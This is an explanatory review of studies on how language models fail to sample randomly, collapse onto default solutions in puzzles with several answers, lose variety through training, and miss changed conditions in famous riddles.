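Jang and colleagues next compared ten prompts on GPT-4o, using the five targets from their checkpoint tests. The table gives the mean total variation distance (TV) from those targets. Always giving the most likely answer results in a mean TV of 0.54.

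| What the prompt contained | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| The plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's earlier results, with a request to correct them | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
| The earlier results and the target, described as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| A warning that named the bias and told the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
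| Twenty examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Four reasoning steps to follow silently | 0.43 |
| A procedure for turning a random number into an answer | 0.48 |
| A request for a list of 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| A request for the probabilities, from which software then drew answers | 0.03 |

The warning about bias had no overall benefit, but it changed the answers. On the 70/30 target, it reduced the TV from 0.30 to 0.125. Another target gave 1 and 5 a probability of 40% each, 2 and 4 a probability of 10% each, and 3 none. On that target, the warning raised the TV from 0.60 to 0.78, which is possible only if 1 and 5 together made up no more than 22% of the replies. So the warning shifted the model from the most likely answers to unlikely ones, much as a ban does.

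The silent-reasoning result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning before its reply and the prompt told it to write only the result, so it had nowhere to work through the steps. It still did fairly well on the coin flip, with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.11.

For the 70/30 target, the model had to write a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but all its numbers lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On two of the other targets, most of the answers didn't follow from the number the model had written.

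### Whether describing is simply easier

Both successful prompts ask for a description of the whole distribution in one reply, as verbalized sampling does. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model knows the distribution but can't act on it. For these targets, knowing the distribution means little more than copying the probabilities from the prompt. Ordinary software then makes the draws, and the remaining TV of 0.03 is about what chance would produce in 200 draws.

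A list of 20 answers takes more work, but the model can produce it by counting instead of choosing at random. GPT-4o wrote the items in almost the same order every time. Its lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, which gives the right totals but doesn't look like a series of real flips. Gu and colleagues found the same weakness in longer lists, some of which repeated a pattern every ten numbers. The first number in each list was also far from random across calls. A program that needs one answer should therefore pick a position in the list at random instead of taking the first item.

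Jang and colleagues grant that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it. They say this is their point, because many programs rely on sampling when they could use the description. That is good practical advice, but it doesn't show whether a model knows a distribution it can't sample from. Testing that requires a prompt that doesn't state the probabilities.

### Simulated survey respondents

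Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe an imaginary person, called a persona, to the model and ask it to answer a question as that person. They repeat this with many personas to estimate how a population would respond. The method treats each reply as a random draw from the answers that people like that persona would give.

Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, using 100 personas and 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each persona had a race, sex, age, education, income and political party. The researchers ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57 of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80, a single answer made up more than 90% of the replies. A persona with six characteristics represents many people who disagree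 with one another, so its answers should vary even if one real person's might not.

When the researchers combined the answers of all the personas, the mean total variation distance (TV) from the real survey results was 0.46. When they instead asked the model once per question, without a persona, what share of the population would choose each answer, the mean TV fell to 0.22. Personas based on the actual respondents to each question did no better than the original ones, at 0.48, so poorly chosen personas don't explain the difference. Asking for the shares directly was also more accurate than using personas on three smaller open models.

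The model can't copy the answer from the prompt here, so this is much better evidence that it has information its single replies don't show. It may have learned some of the results directly, since Pew publishes its surveys. Even on the 25 questions where describing did worst, it was more accurate (0.34 against 0.49). But a TV of 0.22 is a large error for a poll, and Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check the accuracy in advance for a population without real survey data.

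Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the TV by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls to the model. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order produced 60% of the gain, and changing only the wording produced 56%. Random changes to spacing and punctuation produced 13%, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15%.

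Some defaults depend on where an option appears in the list. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", they favoured "up". When the list began with "up, down", they favoured "left" and "right". If a model has a fixed preference for a position, shuffling the options will vary its answers, although the randomness comes from the program that does the shuffling.

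Almost any spread of answers is closer to a real survey than one repeated answer, so more varied answers aren't necessarily realistic. Jang and colleagues checked whether the method also improved the simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans. The direction of the difference was right on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16, which is a small but encouraging improvement. On questions with only two options, the method made one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, less accurate, raising its TV from 0.15 to 0.22.

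### Drawing the number in code

Many assistants can now run code, but this does not guarantee fresh random numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python programs, the models called Python's random number function but kept getting the same draws. The function calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed, and each call opened a new session that apparently began with the same seed. Python normally takes a fresh seed from the operating system, so the fault probably lay in the sandbox, the closed environment in which the code ran.

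An extra instruction to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes left out the line that sets the seed, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. A developer who relies on code should check the results over many calls, because a single reply looks equally random whether or not the numbers are biased.

The other option is to put a random number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave a model the number 0.639 and asked it to choose one of seven colours. The model multiplied the number by seven, rounded the result down to 4, and chose purple, the colour in position 4 when counting from zero. With a new number for each call, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights matched a uniform target closely enough to pass the test. Matching a bell curve required 8 billion weights.

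In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a seed and the code of a random number generator, and had them work through the long calculation without running the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the results right for digits. But when models had to choose the seed themselves, they kept choosing the same ones.

A program that has a random number can use it to simulate a coin flip without a language model. Giving the model a random number is more useful when the options only emerge as the model writes, as in Geng and colleagues' method for stories.

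### Random strings that the model writes itself

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) found an instruction that works with one answer per call and no outside help. Following it, the model writes a random string of characters and then uses the string to calculate its choice. Computers store each character as a number, so a model can add up the codes and take the remainder after dividing by ten. For a 70/30 choice, remainders from 0 to 6 could mean A and those from 7 to 9 could mean B. The codes in "q7Zk4" add up to 417, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the answer is B.

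On a 30/70 coin flip, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time when asked directly. With the string, its distance from the target, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell by 92%. The remaining error was about five times that of a real random number generator. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did about as well as the generator. Against ten rock-paper-scissors programs designed to exploit patterns, a model lost on average when told to play randomly but roughly broke even with the string.

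Jang and colleagues conclude that written procedures can't repair sampling, and the results for GPT-4o show that this is too broad. Their procedure had the model choose a number between 0 and 1 in one go, and that choice has a strong default of its own. A string spreads the choice over many characters. Suppose that a model decides between heads and tails by checking whether the sum of the codes is odd or even, and that each character has a 75% chance of an odd code. With a single character, the split is 75/25. With n independent characters, the TV from a fair coin is

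½ × (2 × 0.25)ⁿ

which is only about 0.0005 for ten characters. Adding them up nearly removes a strong bias in each one.

The calculation assumes that each character varies independently of the others, but models don't always write strings that way. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". Characters that are the same in every call add no variety. They also tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all six used some characters much more than others. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. This unevenness matters less if the model adds up the whole string, but a model that used only the first character would pass the bias directly to its answer.

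Guo and colleagues' own method has the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each, and compare them position by position. It writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. If both characters come from the same biased distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, so

probability of a 1 = (1 − probability of a tie) ÷ 2

A model that used 29 characters equally often would have a tie in one position out of 29, which gives a probability of 48.3%. The 16 digits form a binary number, which the model converts into a number between 0 and 1 and then into an answer.

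The two-string method came closer to the target than asking directly or using a single string in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. The comparison favours the two-string method, because the targets were continuous distributions such as the bell curve, and Misaki and Akiba designed their single-string method mainly for choosing from a list. The two strings also aren't truly independent, because the first is in the context when the model writes the second. Shuffling is supposed to break any link between them, but the model has to choose the shuffled order itself.

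## Puzzles with several correct answers

When a model solves a logic puzzle or draws up a staff rota, more than one answer is often correct. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cara can't work on Tuesday, there are four possible rotas.

| Rota | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| 2 | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday |
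| 3 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday |
| 4 | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday |

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave larger puzzles of this kind to four open models: Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In each puzzle, five entities (E1 to E5) each take a different value from V1 to V5, and a list of exclusions leaves exactly two, four or six solutions. They told the models that any solution was acceptable, and sent each of the 72 puzzles 32 times, in separate requests. They also took 48 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a public set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and removed clues until two, three or four solutions remained.

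### How few of the solutions appear

On the six-solution puzzles, the default made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers. If a model chose uniformly, its most frequent solution would make up about 26% of 32 answers. On ZebraLogic puzzles with four solutions, the default made up 65% to 78%, compared with 35% under uniform choice. Models also tended to have the same default. Any two of the three smaller models had the same default on 63% to 81% of the symbolic puzzles, whereas they would agree on about 30% if one of them chose at random.

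To compare puzzles with different numbers of solutions, Hou and Tang use a measure called breadth:

breadth = 1 ÷ (B × Σ qᵢ²)

Here B is the number of solutions and qᵢ is the share of valid answers that give solution i. If a model gives the four rotas in shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the squares of those shares add up to 0.52, so breadth is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.52), or about 48%. An even spread scores 100%, and a model that always gives the same rota scores 25%. Breadth ignores wrong answers, so it needs a second figure, validity, which is the percentage of all requests that return a complete, correct solution.

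Larger commercial models narrow their answers in the same way. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) tested seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on five kinds of problem, from colouring a graph to writing short Python programs. The effective number of solutions (1 ÷ Σ qᵢ²) averaged between 1.17 and 1.47 per problem. Sending more requests hardly increased the variety. The hardest Python problems given to GPT-5.6 Sol had about 355 known solutions each, but 512 replies to a problem contained an average of 1.34 different correct ones.

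The prompts caused some of this narrowness. The algebra prompts included guidance on the order of operations. Without it, eight correct replies from GPT-5.6 Sol contained, on average, nearly one more distinct solution.

People spread their answers more widely than language models do. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 puzzles, each with three to eight solutions, to 104 American adults, and gave each puzzle 100 times to each of three models. They measured the entropy of the correct answers as a fraction of its maximum, so 0 means all the correct answers were the same solution and 1 means they were spread evenly across the solutions.

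| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Find a shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Place rooks so that none attacks another | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper: name one cell that must be safe, or must be a mine | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku: name one cell where a given digit can go | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

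The prompts asked the models for the first correct answer that came to mind, which is almost asking for the default. A more neutral prompt might have narrowed the gap. Telling the models to answer like a human participant didn't reliably make their answers more varied. The figures also compare many people with a single model. When people solved two puzzles in a row, their first answer partly predicted their second, even if the puzzles were unrelated. Individuals may therefore have fixed habits too, such as where on the board they start looking, and some of the variety may come from pooling people with different habits.

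### Unlikely answers are still within reach

A model that always returns rota 3 may be unable to find the other rotas, or it may be able to find them but still return rota 3. Counting its answers can't distinguish the two. Hou and Tang therefore added facts that rule out every solution except one. For instance, adding "Ann works on Wednesday" leaves only rota 4. A model that couldn't produce rota 4 would fail this version of the puzzle.

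On the symbolic puzzles, the models gave the one remaining solution in 95% to 100% of cases on average. These included solutions that had made up only 4% to 10% of their answers to the original puzzle. Success on ZebraLogic was lower, at 77% to 100%, but the models did about as well with rare solutions as with their defaults.

Hou and Tang left one of OLMo's earlier answers in the context and gave it the same puzzle again. The share of that answer rose by 15 percentage points if it was the model's answer at temperature zero, and by 33 if it was a less likely alternative. But when an added fact called for another solution, OLMo was as successful as before.

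The added facts also make the puzzle easier. For half of the targets on six-solution puzzles, Hou and Tang had to give the values of two or three of the five entities. The test therefore shows that a model can reach a rare solution with help, but it can't show whether the model considered that solution when it answered the original puzzle.

### The first solution a search would find

If models can produce the other solutions, what decides which one they give? Hou and Tang propose that models answer as if they followed a simple search:

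1. Count how many values the facts leave open for each entity, and start with the entity that has the fewest.
2. Give it the first value, in the order the prompt states them, that is still available.
3. Move on to the entity with the next fewest, and so on. If nothing fits, go back and change an earlier choice.
4. Report the first complete solution.

In the rota puzzle, Cara has two possible days, while Ann and Ben have three each, so the search starts with Cara and gives her Monday. If name order breaks the tie between Ann and Ben, Ann gets Tuesday and Ben gets Wednesday, which is rota 3. A search that takes everyone in name order gives Ann Monday, Ben Tuesday and Cara Wednesday. This is rota 1, which is equally correct.

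Placing the person with the fewest possible days first is an old technique in scheduling software, called the minimum-remaining-values heuristic. It reduces dead ends because it assigns days to the people who are hardest to place while there are still days to choose from.

Hou and Tang formed the hypothesis from answers they had already collected, so they needed new puzzles to test it. They wrote 48, each in four versions, and recorded the predictions before running the models. The table covers the versions for which the two searches predict different solutions. Invalid replies count as mismatches.

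| Model | Replies matching fewest candidates first | Replies matching name order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 11% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 48% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 16% |

These puzzles had four or six solutions, so a random guess would match either prediction 17% to 25% of the time. The "fewest candidates first" prediction matched the models' answers much more often than that, and the name-order prediction matched them less often. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the two was 40 percentage points. In a check Hou and Tang added afterwards, the "fewest candidates first" prediction matched a model's most frequent answer in 63% to 69% of all the versions.

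Many replies still don't fit this explanation. When the researchers modelled the answers as a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice, random choice received 28% to 48% of the weight. The entity with the fewest candidates also appears in the most exclusions, as Cara does in the rota, so a model that started with the most-mentioned entity would give the same answers. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

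Hou and Tang stress that the rule describes what models output, not how they compute it. They also cut off the reasoning that models write before answering at various points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut, to measure how often it reached the original solution. That share rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the point where the model first guessed a value ("Suppose E4 = V2"). This first guess was the one the rule would try first in 18 of 23 cases for OLMo, but in only 10 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b, even though the rule predicts gpt-oss-20b's final answers fairly well. The sample is small, but the gpt-oss-20b result is a good reason not to read the rule as a description of the model's steps.

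### Changing the order of the values

If a default is the first solution in some order, changing the order should change the default. If the rota prompt listed the days as Wednesday, Tuesday, Monday, the first solution would give Cara Wednesday, Ann Tuesday and Ben Monday, which is rota 2.

Hou and Tang tested this with arbitrary words as values, so that a familiar sequence such as V1, V2, V3 couldn't affect the result. Reversing the order raised the share of the solution predicted for the new order by 42 to 49 points. The reversal changed both the order in which the prompt introduced the values and the order in which it listed each entity's exclusions. When Hou and Tang varied these separately, the first accounted for 38 to 42 points and the second for only 4 to 7. A search would produce this difference because it stops at the first value that works but has to check every exclusion, wherever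 it appears. In ZebraLogic, reversing the values produced a shift of 33 to 41 points.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures. They flipped Minesweeper and Sudoku boards, translated the answers back to the original cells, and compared them with the answers to the unflipped boards. The total variation distance (TV), where 1 means no overlap, averaged 0.21 for people and 0.68 to 0.92 for the three models. When they flipped the boards from top to bottom, GPT-5.6 Sol's TV was 1.00, so it chose different cells almost every time. A model would behave like this if it scanned each board in a fixed direction and reported the first correct cell, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They also outlined some of the correct cells and an equal number of wrong ones. The models' correct answers were then almost always outlined cells, while people moved towards those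 cells less than half as much.

A prompt can also tell a model how to search. Hou and Tang told models which entity to consider first, which values to try first, and to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. They chose orders that led to a solution neither search would normally reach first. On the symbolic puzzles, the share of answers giving that solution rose by 39 to 72 percentage points.

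A template error in the first ZebraLogic runs showed how closely gpt-oss-20b followed the prompt's wording. The prompt was meant to instruct models to fill the grid "from House 1 to House 3", but the error left only "from House 3". Where the two search orders lead to different solutions, 61% of the model's answers matched a search starting at the last house. After Hou and Tang corrected the prompt, 77% matched a search starting at the first.

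### Random orders and requests for a random choice

These effects suggest that changing the order with every request could produce varied solutions. Hou and Tang tried two methods. In randomised presentation, software relabels the values and shuffles the facts before each request, then translates the answer back into the original labels. In the other, the puzzle stays the same, but the software adds a randomly chosen search order to the prompt.

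They compared these with three more familiar approaches: telling the model to choose a solution uniformly at random, raising the temperature by 0.25, and asking the model to list every solution before choosing one. The table shows breadth on the six-solution puzzles, with validity in brackets.

| Prompt or setting | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 41% (98%) | 34% (91%) | 45% (100%) |
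| Randomised presentation | 77% (97%) | 78% (92%) | 81% (100%) |
| Random search order | 73% (98%) | 85% (96%) | 84% (99%) |
| Instruction to choose at random | 37% (99%) | 35% (91%) | 46% (100%) |
| Temperature raised by 0.25 | 41% (99%) | 41% (90%) | 54% (100%) |
| List every solution, then choose | 34% (100%) | 66% (67%) | 70% (97%) |

The instruction to choose at random had almost no effect on breadth. Over all 72 puzzles it changed it by −2 to +2 points, while randomised presentation added 28 to 39 points and a random search order added 26 to 42.

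The rota shows why. Suppose a model has no randomness, always starts with Cara and takes the days in the order given. If it is asked a hundred times to choose at random, it returns rota 3 every time, because Monday is always listed first. If software shuffles the days, the six possible orders lead the same model to rotas 2 and 3 twice each and to rotas 1 and 4 once each. Its breadth rises from 25% to 90%, and every answer is still correct. Breadth doesn't reach 100% because some rotas result from more orders than others.

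Shuffling the options in simulated surveys works on the same principle. Hou and Tang tested only one wording of the random-choice instruction, so another wording might work better.

The size of the gains also supports the search explanation, because a vaguer theory that prompts matter somehow couldn't have predicted it. Before the runs, Hou and Tang used their mixture of search procedures to forecast how much randomised presentation would add on the six-solution puzzles. They predicted 34, 45 and 32 points for Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo and gpt-oss-20b, and measured 36, 45 and 36.

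The other methods have drawbacks that vary by model. Having OLMo list every solution made its answers more varied, but a third of its replies to the six-solution puzzles were then invalid. To list the solutions, the model has to solve the puzzle several times, whereas listing random numbers requires no reasoning. Raising the temperature by 0.5 instead of 0.25 left OLMo and gpt-oss-20b with almost no valid answers.

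On ZebraLogic, the gains were smaller. Randomised presentation added 13 to 26 points and a random search order added 11 to 24, compared with 1 to 5 for the instruction to choose at random. The largest loss of validity was 4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B with randomised presentation. A specified search order made replies 14% to 72% longer, while randomised presentation made them 2% to 6% longer. In the first runs, Hou and Tang's software couldn't read many of the answers produced with a random search order because the models had laid them out differently, which made the method seem to greatly reduce validity. They fixed the software and repeated the main comparisons.

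Randomising the order of the values and clues still left breadth on ZebraLogic 12 to 15 points below the forecast, so order explains only part of those defaults. A preference for the published solutions doesn't seem to explain the rest. Each puzzle originally had a single published solution, which stays correct when clues are removed and which a model might have memorised, but the models gave it about as often as the forecast predicted, within 0.6 points.

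### What training does to the choice of solution

Hou and Tang ran the 72 symbolic puzzles on three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think.

| Checkpoint | Share of the default | Breadth | Success when added facts leave one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 64% | 59% | 99.9% |
| After DPO | 70% | 53% | 99.3% |
| After RL | 70% | 53% | 99.7% |

The model already had strong defaults after SFT, and it could still reach the other solutions after every stage. The increase at DPO may not come from the training, because the chat template also adds a different system prompt from that stage on. Hou and Tang didn't test the base model, so these figures don't show how much SFT contributed. The small changes after SFT fit Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the Think model loses most of its variety during SFT and changes little afterwards.

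RL made no measurable difference here, but it can narrow answers considerably when a program rewards any correct solution. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B, Karouzos and colleagues found that RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems, more than any other stage after SFT removed on any task. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL methods on each of five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct replies were less likely to differ after training. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward, depending on the method. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of problem, which may be why the effect is so much larger than in OLMo 3 7B Think.

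Every correct solution earns the same reward, so d'Aliberti and colleagues trace the narrowing to the way training proceeds. In a simplified model with one logit for each possible solution and no penalty for moving away from the starting point, an average training step raises the logit of correct solution i in proportion to

πᵢ × (1 − P)

where πᵢ is the solution's current probability and P is the total probability of all correct solutions. Suppose a model gives rota 3 with a probability of 40% and rota 1 with 10%, and is right 70% of the time overall. The push is 0.12 for rota 3 and 0.03 for rota 1. Rota 3 pulls further ahead with each step, which makes its next push larger still by comparison. The process stops only when the model is always right, because 1 − P is then zero.

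Training also often misses rare solutions. The model learns from replies it has just produced, and in these experiments it produced 16 at a time for each problem. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of such groups, and training can't directly reward a solution that doesn't appear.

As a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose saving one example of each correct solution when the model first finds it, and continuing to train on all the saved examples equally. They tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, the probability that two correct replies differ was 0.004 after ordinary RL and 0.376 with saved examples. The model also solved 75% of problems within eight attempts, up from 44%. Saving only the first solution to each problem gave a probability of 0.218, so more than half of the gain in variety came from training again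 on any past success at all. The method can preserve only solutions the model has already found.

They also changed some problems after the model had answered, for example by withdrawing one of the colours in a graph, and allowed eight more attempts if none of the first eight answers still worked. On graph colouring, the model trained with saved examples ended up with a valid answer 68 percentage points more often than the model trained with ordinary RL. This might mean that ordinary RL had left the model unable to find the alternatives, unlike Hou and Tang's models. But the ordinary RL model had also failed far more of the original graph problems, so it may just have been worse at colouring graphs.

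## Famous puzzles with a changed condition

Hou and Tang's models usually found the one remaining solution when an added fact ruled out the others. Most of those puzzles were new, so the models had no familiar answer to repeat. When a condition is changed in a famous puzzle, a model may give the familiar answer even though it no longer fits. Psychologists studied the same problem in people long before language models existed.

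### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 Abraham Luchins described experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it into the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several problems that need this method, people get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. People who have practised the long method tend to keep using it (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, 2025). This tendency is usually called a *mental set*, which *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes as one path to a solution gradually narrowing the search for others.

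With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method leaves 42, and only the short one works. Sticking to the long method out of habit wastes effort when both methods work, but gives a wrong answer here. The altered riddles in this section are like this problem.

Haq and colleagues tested two Llama models and GPT-4o for mental sets. They used short sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which a person can solve quickly by ignoring the sevens, and longer ones such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. Giving the models the long sums first didn't make them take more steps on the short ones. The researchers conclude that the models have mental sets anyway, because they took three steps instead of one when told to reason step by step, but that prompt asked for steps. The printed answer key is wrong for two of the six short sums and one of the six long ones. For example, it gives 15 for 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, where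 the answer is 16. If the team marked replies against that key, a perfect model would have scored 4 out of 6 on the short sums and 5 out of 6 on the long ones, and no model scored higher.

*MemTrapBench* (2026) follows Luchins's design more closely. A conversation repeats one complicated strategy for 30 to 40 turns, then the user poses a similar-looking problem that has a simple shortcut.

### Riddles without the trick

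Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the straightforward answer became the right one. They didn't need a practice phase, because famous riddles already appear in models' training data. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left.

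Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, without extended reasoning. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the replies, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its marks. It marked leniently, accepting trick answers that made logical sense, such as a cowboy riding out on a Monday because his horse is called Sunday. The researchers had planned to accept only the plain answer, and all nine models also did worse on the altered riddles under that rule.

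People showed the opposite pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave 100 adults three original riddles and three altered ones. The adults answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly. They looked for a trick in 11.6% of the altered riddles, while the models did so in 49.7%.

This shows that the altered questions aren't especially confusing. But it compares models that had probably seen many of the riddles with people who mostly hadn't, because the researchers excluded the few answers from participants who already knew a riddle. Someone who knows the horse riddle well might also answer "Friday" before hearing the whole question.

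### Models that can recite the riddle

Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. A program scored each continuation from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the continuation and the real text. They counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. They chose 40% because, in a pilot, 20% often wasn't enough to identify the riddle, while 60% left little except the closing question, "How is that possible?", which any model could guess.

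Models that remembered more riddles did better on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. When a model recalled one riddle better than another by one standard deviation, its odds of solving the better-recalled riddle (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.43 times as high. But its odds of answering the altered copy of that riddle correctly were only 0.76 times as high, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

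So remembering a riddle makes its altered copy harder, but the drop of 7 percentage points is small compared with the 34-point gap between the two kinds of question. The recall test may understate the effect, because a model can remember that the horse is called Friday without remembering the exact wording. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle nearly verbatim but closely paraphrased many others.

| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Originals correct | Altered riddles correct |
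|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, but on the altered copies Claude had the worst score and Gemini had by far the best. A model can therefore have a riddle memorized and still detect that it has changed. The score nearly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but there was no such gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, so newer models don't reliably do better.

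### Mathematics problems and puzzles for reasoning models

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning before answering usually made models more likely to miss the changed condition. Its dataset, ReasoningTrap, has 164 questions. For the mathematics part, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 90 problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and of 130 of the hardest problems in the MATH500 set. A stronger model, o4-mini, screened these versions, and a person with mathematical training checked those that passed, which left 34 problems from the AIME and 50 from MATH500.

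The other 80 questions are versions of ten famous puzzles, changed to remove the difficulty. In one, the task is to measure exactly 3 gallons with four jugs, one of which holds 3 gallons. In another, twelve coins are all identical, but one is rumoured to be heavier, and the task is to find the heavier coin.

The researchers compared each model that reasons at length with a similar model that doesn't, or with the same model answering without long reasoning. They asked each question 16 times. The table shows the percentage of correct replies, first without long reasoning and then with it.

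| Models | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43 → 30 | 47 → 31 | 68 → 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 → 21 | 54 → 23 | 65 → 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 → 47 | 36 → 32 | 73 → 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 46 → 40 | 47 → 38 | 54 → 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 → 46 | 50 → 48 | 66 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 46 → 42 | 41 → 35 | 30 → 38 |

The losses are large for the Qwen3 models and small for several others, and QwQ-32B did better on the puzzles than the model it came from. More reasoning can also help. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 27% of the altered MATH500 problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at the middle one.

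The mathematics results need particular care, because some of the answer keys are wrong. Of the six sample problems that the researchers print, three have faulty answers:

- One asks for every real x for which (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) ÷ ghi, where the letters are the numbers from 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The solution gives 1/36, but (2×3×5 − 1×4×6) ÷ (7×8×9) is 1/84.
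- A third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number above 1, so no least value exists.

A model that correctly answered 3 to the first problem would get no credit, while one that forgot to check the denominator would get credit. Such errors could make reasoning look more harmful than it is, though six examples can't show how common they are. The puzzles are better evidence, since their answers are mostly obvious. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) later reused the dataset to test a way of correcting rigid reasoning, but kept only 52 mathematics problems and 33 puzzles.

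### How the reasoning loses the condition

A model could fail these puzzles because it never takes in the changed condition. To check this, Jang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each reply with the question and the correct solution. On the puzzles, 96% of Qwen3-32B's replies with reasoning passed, but only 38% of those ended with the right answer. The model usually started correctly and then went wrong. However, the check was lenient, since a reply passed if any part of it resembled a step of the correct solution.

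The researchers also used vectors to measure how similar each paragraph of the reasoning was to the solutions of the altered and original problems. Accuracy hardly fell until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. When the more advanced reasoning models answered wrongly, the share of such paragraphs tended to grow as the reasoning went on.

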